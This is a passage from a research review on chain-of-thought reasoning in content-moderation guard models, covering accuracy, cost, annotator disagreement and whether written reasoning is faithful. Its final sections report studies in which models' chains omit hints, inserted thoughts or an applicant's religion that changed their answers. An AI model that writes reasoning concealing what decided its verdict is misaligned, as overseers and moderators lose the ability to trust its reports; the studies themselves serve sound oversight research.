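| Definitions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Definitions and step-by-step instruction | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Definitions and worked examples | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Series of separate questions | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The step-by-step instruction raised all three models' scores by 0.10 to 0.25. But it also included guidance to consider how the classes differ and which features of each appear in the post, so the gain may come from that guidance. The models could also answer the first prompt freely before a second prompt converted their answers into a fixed format, so the first prompt wasn't strict direct classification. Worked examples did about as well as the instruction.

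Reasoning barely helped with the hardest class, calls to overthrow the government. On average, the models recognized 26% of them with definitions alone and 27% with the step-by-step instruction. The definition required a call for force, but many of the posts in this class that every model and prompt misclassified demanded the chancellor's dismissal without mentioning force, so reasoning could not match them to the definition. The competition's winning system scored 0.71, well above the best prompt, though probably on different posts.

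These results broadly fit what *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found outside moderation. In models not trained to reason, asking for a chain of thought generally improved average performance slightly but made answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from the request and took considerably longer to respond.

Images may be another case where written reasoning helps slightly more. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) introduced ResponseGuard, which screens text and images without writing any reasoning, and compared it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard trained on the same collection of examples. ResponseGuard was slightly better at recognizing harmful replies (F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) but worse at recognizing harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7). The gap was one point on text-only requests and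 four to five points on two sets of images.

When the reasoning guard generated new chains of thought for the same inputs, 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed. Na suspects that both guards process images poorly, since only about 6% of the reasoning guard's attention went to the image when it produced its verdict. But the two guards use different underlying models, so this experiment can't show whether reasoning caused the difference in accuracy.

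### When a platform can tolerate few wrongful flags

Accuracy and F1 describe a guard at one setting, but a platform can usually change that setting. The guard gives each text a score, such as the probability it assigns to "unsafe", and the platform flags everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but also lowers recall. A platform that can tolerate wrongful flags on only 1% of acceptable posts needs to know the guard's recall at the threshold that meets that limit.

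Chegini and colleagues measured this on nine safety tests with a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained on GuardReasoner's data:

| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

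Reasoning raised accuracy, but at the strictest threshold the model caught only about a third as many harmful texts as it did without reasoning. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. At a 1% false positive rate, the model would wrongly flag 990 posts with or without reasoning. It would catch 138 violations with reasoning and 400 without it.

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the loss of recall. The training examples included reasoning, so turning the reasoning off may have put the model at a disadvantage. Na's labels-only model, which had learned to answer directly, showed no such disadvantage.

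Reasoning affected accuracy less consistently in eight models without this training. It raised accuracy in six, five of them by less than three percentage points, and lowered it in the other two by about two points. But it reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate in all eight, by 2 to 24 points.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to how reasoning changes the model's scores. After writing a chain that argues for one answer, the model gives that answer a probability near 100%, even when the answer is wrong. For example, a platform might accept at most 10 wrongful flags per 1,000 harmless posts. If reasoning gives 30 of those posts a score of 0.99, and most violations also score 0.99, no threshold can catch most violations without flagging all 30 harmless posts. Without reasoning, the same 30 posts might score between 0.6 and 0.8, below the clearest violations.

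LeanGuard showed a similar advantage, catching 44.8% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. These are two different models, so the test by Chegini and colleagues, which turned reasoning on and off, is better evidence that reasoning itself causes the loss.

Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without it. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised this recall from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, but direct classification was still better overall.

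Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning worked well for checking answers against a source, but helped less on the safety tests. For Qwen2.5-32B, averaging gave an accuracy of 82.2%, slightly better than either mode alone. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was 33.0%, between 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without it. Averaging over many chains for the same post might also produce more finely graded scores, but each additional chain would require more compute.

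### Tokens and seconds

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day. Sai and colleagues timed three models with 8 billion parameters on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centers use to run AI. The last column is a calculation from their times and assumes that each GPU handles one post at a time:

| Model | Tokens written per item | Seconds per item | GPUs for 10 million posts a day |
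|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (direct) | 4 | 0.11 | 13 |
| CoLaGuard (internal reasoning) | 13 | 0.34 | 40 |
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 289 | 4.41 | 510 |

GuardReasoner would need 44 million seconds of processing, or about 510 days, for 10 million posts. Generating even a few hundred tokens is slow because a model writes them one after another.

A GPU can process many posts together, which narrows the gap. When Sreedhar and colleagues did this on eight older GPUs, direct classification took 0.019 seconds per item on average. Full reasoning took 2.7 times as long, and one sentence of reasoning took 1.35 times as long. Processing posts together reduces the number of GPUs a platform needs, but each post must still wait for its chain to finish.

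The chains in this example add up to about 2.9 billion tokens a day. *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), published by Zentropi, which sells a competing model, lists prices of $0.03 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. At those prices, the reasoning would cost about $87 a day with gpt-oss-120b or $7,200 with GPT-5.4, and probably more, because providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Including a 1,000-token policy with every post would add about $300 or $25,000 a day. The choice of model therefore affects the bill far more than whether it uses reasoning.

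Delay matters most when a system has to act before people see the content, as in a live chat. On a less powerful GPU, Na measured a median delay of 10.12 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL-3B and 0.068 seconds for ResponseGuard. ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a chatbot's reply after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A platform would need a stricter threshold for interrupting replies, which would let more harmful text through.

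### Reasoning only about uncertain posts

A platform can save most of this cost with a cascade, in which a fast model labels every post and passes only the uncertain ones to a slower model or a person. The average delay is

t<sub>fast</sub> + q × t<sub>slow</sub>

where q is the share of posts that the fast model passes on. With Na's times and q at 10%, the average is 0.068 + 0.1 × 10.12, or about 1.1 seconds. The reasoning model would still account for 94% of the processing time, so the savings depend mainly on how few posts reach it.

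A cascade works only if the fast model's confidence predicts its mistakes. ResponseGuard made errors in 17.2% of all cases, but in only 5.5% of the half it was most confident about, so its error rate on the other half was about 29%. Sending that other half to a reasoning model would improve the results only if the reasoning model made fewer errors on those cases. Na recommends this cascade but did not test it.

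A cascade also can't correct the fast model's high-confidence errors. If the model labels a quoted insult as an attack with high confidence, the post never reaches the second stage. A platform could reduce this risk by sending every post with quotation marks or a reporting verb to the second stage, whatever its score, and by having people check a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

### Reasoning in internal states

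CoLaGuard, the model that Sai and colleagues built, tries to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. Its training has three stages:

1. The model learns to write a full chain of thought before the labels, using the same training data as GuardReasoner.
2. The researchers remove the first step of each chain, then the second, and so on. In place of each written step, the model gets one additional internal step.
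3. They remove any text that is left, so that the model takes six internal steps and then gives its labels.

Normally, a model generates a word and then uses it as the next input. In an internal step, CoLaGuard uses a mixture instead. By the end of training, 60% of the mixture comes from the model's last internal state and 40% from an average of the words it predicts are likely to come next. The average keeps the input similar to the ordinary text the model learned from. A version without the average had an F1 of 81.8, compared with 83.8 for CoLaGuard.

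CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy with about one thirteenth of the delay. Its F1 rose steadily from 80.9 with no internal steps to 83.8 with all six. Sai and colleagues present this as a check that the steps contribute, but they trained the model to finish with six steps, so removing some may lower F1 just by disrupting the model. The study also didn't test a version of the same model trained only on labels. Na found that such a version could match a reasoning guard, so CoLaGuard's accuracy may come mostly from its training data. The internal steps also produce no text for a moderator to read.

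### The decision models of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several companies released models that answer without writing anything. According to Vitund's *cox-1-3b*, a decision model like these takes a text and a set of questions with fixed answers and returns a probability for every answer in a single pass. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who complains about being charged twice. The system must decide which team should handle the message and how urgent it is, and neither decision requires it to write any text.

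Сизов (2026), in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, reports that the trend began in September with TypeSafe AI's Jev, and that OpenAI and Amazon soon followed with their own models. In October, Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, a decision model for moderation. According to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, it reads a platform's policy and scores a message in several categories at once. Musubi says this takes less than 50 milliseconds. Because the model reads the policy, a platform can change it without retraining the model.

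Older guard models also answer in one pass, but many of them learned a fixed list of harms. Decision models are meant to combine that speed with the ability to follow a written policy. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a successor to the CoPE model that Chakrabarti and colleagues had trained on contradictory policies. Zentropi says that the new model can answer many policy questions at once for roughly the price of one. These are some of the company's own results on its benchmark of "steerability", or how closely a model follows the criteria it is given, with the prices it lists:

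| Model | Steerability | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | $0.042 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 |

If these figures are accurate, a model that writes no reasoning can follow a policy almost as well as GPT-5.4, at a small fraction of the price. But Zentropi, which sells CoPE-B-S1, designed the benchmark and chose the competitors. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Because the models differ in size and training, the table can't show whether CoPE-B-S1 would do better if it could reason.

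Decision models can also inherit tendencies from the models they are built on. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, Leybovich (2026) compared requests about China with similar requests about other places. Perplexity's decision model, which is based on the Chinese model family Qwen, scored the requests about China 16 points higher out of 100 on whether they should be restricted. OpenAI's decision model scored both sets almost the same. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, offers a fix for this bias, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. A platform can run the same kind of test by changing only the country or group named in a post and comparing the scores.

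## Does reasoning help where people disagree about what is harmful?

Accuracy and F1 depend on which labels count as correct. In many moderation datasets, several people label each post, and the most common answer becomes the reference label. A model that agrees with the minority is then marked wrong, even if the minority's reading was reasonable.

Such disagreements are common. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive, which matters to a platform that removes hateful posts and allows offensive ones. A small classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the posts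 where the crowdworkers agreed, but on only 58% of the posts where they disagreed.

Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement between annotators, who also marked the words that justified their labels. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they marked largely the same words in 58% of cases, and sometimes exactly the same ones. They apparently saw the same evidence but differed on whether it made the post hateful or only offensive.

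### A three-to-two split

Suppose someone comments on a news story, "People like that shouldn't be teaching our kids." Three of five annotators label the comment as violating, and two label it as acceptable. A model labels it as violating and reports 95% confidence. On a standard test, the model's answer is correct and its high confidence looks like a strength.

As an estimate of how many people would call the post violating, 95% is 35 points too high, because only 60% of the annotators did. It may also be too high as a prediction of the majority label. If 60% of all possible annotators consider the post violating, the probability that at least three of five randomly chosen ones will say so is

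10 × 0.6<sup>3</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.4 + 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.68

The three terms cover three, four and five votes. About one panel in three would have produced the opposite reference label, and the model's answer would then have counted as an error.

Calibration, the usual check on confidence, measures whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies. It can miss this problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post on which 60% of people choose one label. A model that predicts that label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its answer doesn't show that 40% of people disagreed.

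### Confidence on contested posts

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested language models on 10,753 tweets, each labeled by five trained annotators. The table shows the percentage of tweets on which the models matched the majority label. The second column gives the calculated chance that an annotator picked at random from the five is in the majority, which is 60% for a three-to-two split.

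| Votes | One annotator at random | Average of six closed models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100 | 88.3 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| 4–1 | 80 | 71.9 | 80.7 | 77.5 |
| 3–2 | 60 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 59.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with contested tweets, but GPT-4o matched the majority on those tweets about as often as one of the annotators would. Much of the drop in agreement therefore reflects how weak a guide a three-to-two majority is to the right label. The reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in more than reasoning, and both are now old.

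The direction of the errors is more worrying. When three annotators considered a tweet acceptable and two considered it offensive, the models called it offensive more than half the time, agreeing with the majority in only 45.8% of cases.

The researchers measured each model's confidence by running it five times with different amounts of randomness and counting how often it answered "offensive". They compared this share with the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.05 on tweets where annotators were unanimous and 0.19 where they split three to two. Always answering 50% would have given an error of only 0.01 on the split tweets.

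GPT-4o repeated its answers on tweets that divided people, but it may still have been able to predict the division, since it was asked only whether each tweet was offensive. A person can also give the same answer five times while knowing that others disagree. The confidence results don't include o1, so they can't be used to tell whether reasoning made the problem better or worse.

Contested posts also affect a system's overall score. The tweets come from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which deliberately included more contested cases than its initial collection contained. The paper suggests that F1 scores above 0.90 in an earlier competition may be partly due to a test set with few such cases.

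### Why worked reasoning did not change the models' minds

A platform might try to correct a model's view of a contested category by showing it how the platform's own experts reason. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan et al., 2024) tested this idea with six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families, including GPT-4o mini. The models had two subjective tasks: identifying the moral concerns expressed in a text, such as care, loyalty or purity, and identifying emotions such as anger or joy.

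The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, with reasoning written by an expert. They then measured how strongly each model relied on its prior expectations, meaning what it had learned about such tasks in training:

1. They recorded the model's answers after 15 correct examples with matching reasoning.
2. They shuffled the labels and reasoning among the examples, so that neither fitted the text, and recorded the answers again.
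3. They checked whether the answers from step 1 were closer to the human labels or to the answers from step 2.

Shuffling the examples did not considerably change the answers of the larger and more capable models, which suggests that they were not learning from the examples. Their answers after correct examples were closer to their answers after shuffled ones than to the human labels. Chain of thought greatly improved the smallest model's results on emotions but gave the best models almost no benefit on either task.

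Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the larger models have "reasoning priors", habitual ways of reasoning about a task, which the prompt activates but barely changes. When the examples in the prompt were shuffled, human reviewers still rated GPT-4o mini's reasoning as reasonable for 81% of the texts about morality and 89% of those about emotions. A chain can therefore seem reasonable without reflecting the examples meant to guide it.

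The study used only 100 texts per task and did not test written policies. It measured how firm the models' judgments were but not whether they were reasonable, since people can legitimately disagree about the labels.

A larger study of toxicity, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), suggests the problem extends to moderation, although its prompts did not ask for reasoning. Across nine models, adding definitions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. It corrected about half of the errors made with moderate confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings.

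Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. The models flagged less content under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. But their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition matched the dataset, so high confidence doesn't show that a model has been given the right policy.

### Predicting how people will divide

Asking a model what share of people would flag a post is a fairer test of whether it can recognize disagreement. Ni and colleagues ran this kind of test with models of five sizes on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared ordinary models that answered directly, the same models with a chain-of-thought prompt, and reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models also had additional training that rewarded correct answers to problems such as mathematics,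 so writing a chain of thought was not the only difference between them and the ordinary models.

For the hate speech posts, which came from the social network Gab, these are the average gaps between the predicted and actual shares, in percentage points. The prompts contained no worked examples:

| Method | Random posts | Contested posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 22.9 | 23.3 |
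| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Reasoning model | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Small classifier trained on annotators' votes (DeBERTa) | 11.5 | 25.6 |

A chain-of-thought prompt helped on both random and contested posts. The reasoning models did even better on random posts but lost most of that advantage on contested ones. Across all the tasks, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on contested items, while chain of thought beat direct answers in 70%. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely helped.

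None of these methods did well on the contested posts. By definition, between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority on each contested post, so answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. That answer would be useless on ordinary posts, where most people agree. Chain of thought improved predictions on random posts, which suggests that it did more than make the models hedge.

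In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in newer models, including versions of GPT-5.4, and had them estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. One comment called men trash. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, compared with an actual figure of 89%, on the grounds that the comment did not target them.

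Amin and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for when a model applies its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. In their tests with non-binary people, this tended to lower the estimates. That made Qwen3 8B more accurate, because its average estimate without reasoning was 79% when the true average was 63%, but it made Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano less accurate, because their estimates were already slightly too low. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's estimates without making it better at understanding the group.

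### Can a chain keep both sides in view?

There is a good argument for using reasoning on contested posts, because a model that writes before it answers can give reasons for several labels. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose using these reasons to explain why annotators differ. For the comment about teachers, a model could write that "people like that" may refer to a protected group or to people who have behaved badly. Seeing both readings would help a reviewer understand the three-to-two vote.

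When people disagree about what is harmful, a chain of thought that ends in a verdict has to choose between their views. In guard models, reasoning can also push scores toward the extremes, which hides the doubt from anyone who sees only the score. Ni and colleagues compared explanations from a reasoning model and an ordinary model for 40 posts. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. Some standards may be hard to put into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested six psychological tasks that people do worse when they deliberate, and found that chain of thought greatly reduced models' performance on three of them. None of the tasks was moderation.

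Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer evidence for both positions. They tested seven reasoning models on questions about how two sentences relate, with 100 human answers to each. After reasoning, the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers usually matched the spread of human answers more closely. The researchers then gave each model reasoning chains written by the others. In one set of questions, the choice of chain explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only about 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched people's answers. Most of the variation in that match depended on which model read the chain.

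A chain of thought can thus bring a model closer to human opinion overall while mainly affecting which answer ranks first. Whether it preserves disagreement about a post probably depends on the model and on whether the prompt calls for a verdict or the likely range of views. A platform can't assume that a model will accurately estimate how many people hold each view just because its chain lists both sides.

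### When people agree for different reasons

A unanimous vote can also hide disagreement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the words that annotators highlight to justify their labels, and note that people who choose the same label may highlight different words. In a set of Brazilian comments about politicians, agreement was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlighted words, where 1 means perfect agreement. In HateXplain, agreement was low for both, at 0.42 and 0.49.

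Keeping only the words that most annotators highlighted removes these differences, just as a majority vote removes minority labels. Muscato and colleagues found that training small classifiers on the annotators' full range of labels and highlights generally improved results, though not on every measure.

Annotators' reasons for flagging a post matter when a policy changes. Suppose five annotators all flag a post, three because it insults a nationality and two because it calls for a boycott. If the platform later allows calls for boycotts, the two may change their votes while the other three do not. A model can give the right label and one good reason without identifying why everyone objected.

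### Asking for a label or for an estimate

To enforce a rule, a platform needs a single label for each post, based on a stated policy. The prompt should include the policy and ask whether the post breaks it, not whether people would find it offensive. The best reference labels come from trained reviewers who apply that policy and discuss difficult cases. If they still disagree, the platform may need to clarify the rule, because the model's reasoning can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy.

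A platform that has only majority labels as a reference can ask the model for the most likely label several times and count the answers. In Ni and colleagues' tests, this worked better than asking for a percentage, and reasoning models beat ordinary ones in 62.5% of the comparisons that used it. The platform should not treat getting the same answer repeatedly as evidence that people would agree, since GPT-4o also repeated its answers on contested tweets.

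To find posts that divide people, the platform should ask the model what percentage of a named group would object, for example, "What percentage of adult users in Brazil would consider this post hateful?" Ni and colleagues found that these percentages almost always predicted disagreement better than repeated sampling. An ordinary model with a chain-of-thought prompt is a reasonable starting point, but the platform should compare it with direct answers on posts that many people have labelled. If it has enough individual votes, it can also train a small classifier on them.

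The estimate can then help decide which posts go to human reviewers, as Muhumuza and colleagues recommend for contested cases. The range of estimates that sends a post to review has to be wide, because with a typical error of 20 points, a post that divides people evenly could easily receive an estimate of 30% or 70%. The estimate shouldn't determine the label, because a policy may protect a post that most people dislike.

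A platform still needs to ask people in smaller groups what they find harmful. Amin and colleagues found that a single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. But non-binary people and men were better than most of the models at predicting which comments their two groups would judge differently.

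## Does the written reasoning show what decided the case?

A chain of thought can persuade a reader and lead to the right label, yet leave out what decided the case. A chain is plausible if a reader finds it reasonable, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. It can have either property without the other, and a correct label doesn't guarantee either one.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts read chains that four language models had written for questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts judged whether each chain was faithful:

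| | Faithful chain | Unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Chains that led to correct answers were more often judged faithful, but the experts still judged 23% of them unfaithful. The 189 faithful chains with wrong answers show the mistaken reasoning behind those answers. All these labels are informed guesses, because the experts could see only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, and a smooth chain may show none even if it had nothing to do with the answer.

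### Two tests on one post

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning shows what decided the answer by changing the reasoning or the input and checking whether the answer changes. In a dependence test, they cut or corrupt the chain of thought. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer did not depend on that reasoning. In a disclosure test, they add a detail to the input. If the detail changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out a cause.

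In the bus-stop post, the writer reports that a man "called us vermin". A model might use "called us" to identify a reported insult, state this in its chain, and answer "acceptable". If the label changes when researchers reword the post so that the writer calls other people vermin, the chain gave the real cause and passes the disclosure test. It still fails the dependence test if the label stays the same when they delete the chain and leave the post unchanged.

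Suppose the prompt also contains a note that the platform once removed another post by the same writer. With the note, the model writes that repeating "vermin" spreads a dehumanizing comparison, and it answers "violating". If researchers replace this chain with the one from the run without the note, the model answers "acceptable" again. The label depends on the chain, but someone reading the chain would not learn that the note changed the label.

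Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for a faithful chain. Write X for the prompt, including the post, R for the chain and A for the model's answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | R) is low, so someone who reads only the chain can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(X; A | R) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who has the chain.
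- Necessity: changing R changes A.

The completeness equation detects influences that bypass the chain, but it can miss influences that act through the chain without being mentioned in it. The note about the earlier removal changes the label by changing the chain, so the equation could hold exactly even if the chain never mentions the note. A separate check for disclosure is still necessary.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a correct and plausible explanation was unfaithful. Researchers examined the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

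Many researchers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and found that 217 relied on this assumption for their method or a safety claim.

### The founding experiments

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early test of whether written reasoning discloses what influenced an answer. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature and checked whether the chains of thought mentioned it. In one test, which Barez and colleagues summarize, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose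 that letter for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also found that social stereotypes could change answers without appearing in the explanations.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the answers of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model depended on its written reasoning. The model wrote 100 chains for each of many multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut every chain after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue, which clearly changed the answer in one problem about television ownership. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures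 and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%.

On other tasks, the chain hardly mattered. The last column below gives the average chance, over all the points where the researchers cut the chain, that the model's answer differed from its answer after the full chain:

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Dependence on chain |
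|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Everyday text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the logic questions, which matter most for moderation, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have turned almost as many answers from right to wrong as it corrected. Reasoning had much the same effect when models applied policy rules in *AdaGuard*.

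Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. A likely reason is that a model relies less on the chain when it can answer the question without it.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the disclosure test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, or a block of data that listed A as the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

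### Disclosure in newer models

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. How often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer least often (35.5%). A model's company and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

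These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also don't apply to ordinary models that write a chain of thought only when prompted. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), seven such models, including GPT-4o, rarely mentioned the cue that had influenced them.

Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on whether the hint looks helpful or harmful. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same held in moderation, a model's chain of thought would be least likely to mention the cues that usually point to the right label, such as swear words. Those cues mislead a model when the post is harmless, as when someone swears about a late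 train.

The final answer often reveals less than the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched 10,506 responses for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata". In each response, the model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
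| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme example was gpt-oss-120b, the base model of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning contained such words in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 final answers did. The extra training for moderation may have changed this pattern.

The gap is probably smaller than the word search suggests, because search words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent" can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. Even so, a platform that stores only the final explanation is likely to lose much of what the reasoning contained.

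*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models disclose the influence of thoughts inserted into their reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". The inserted thoughts strongly changed the answers, so the models clearly depended on their reasoning. But when the thought was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in only 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. With more plausible thoughts, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 35.3%.

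### The same facts, two verdicts

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions about people but went unmentioned in their written reasoning. This is a less artificial test than a hint that gives away the answer to an exam question. Seven models decided who should get job interviews, loans and university places. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and compared the decisions.

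Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the first, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt when approving the second. It didn't cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

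Some of those decisions would have changed by chance, and the model had no reason to cite religion in those cases. The 12.4% therefore probably understates how often the model cited religion when it mattered. The effects were also small, about five points at most in the hiring test. Models often did cite the factor that influenced them, and the researchers did not count those factors as unmentioned biases.

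The loan example is still a closer guide to moderation than the exam questions are, because a model can write reasoning for either answer to a judgment call. It can describe an angry post as criticism of a policy or as hostility toward the people the policy affects, and each description justifies a different label. If the name of the group decides the label, a single chain won't show it. The only way to detect the influence is to compare the labels for two posts that are identical except for that name.

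### When the answer comes first

A model may also settle on its answer early and keep writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b by trying to predict the final answer from unfinished chains in three ways:

1. A small classifier, or probe, predicted the answer from the model's internal states.
2. The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
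3. Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

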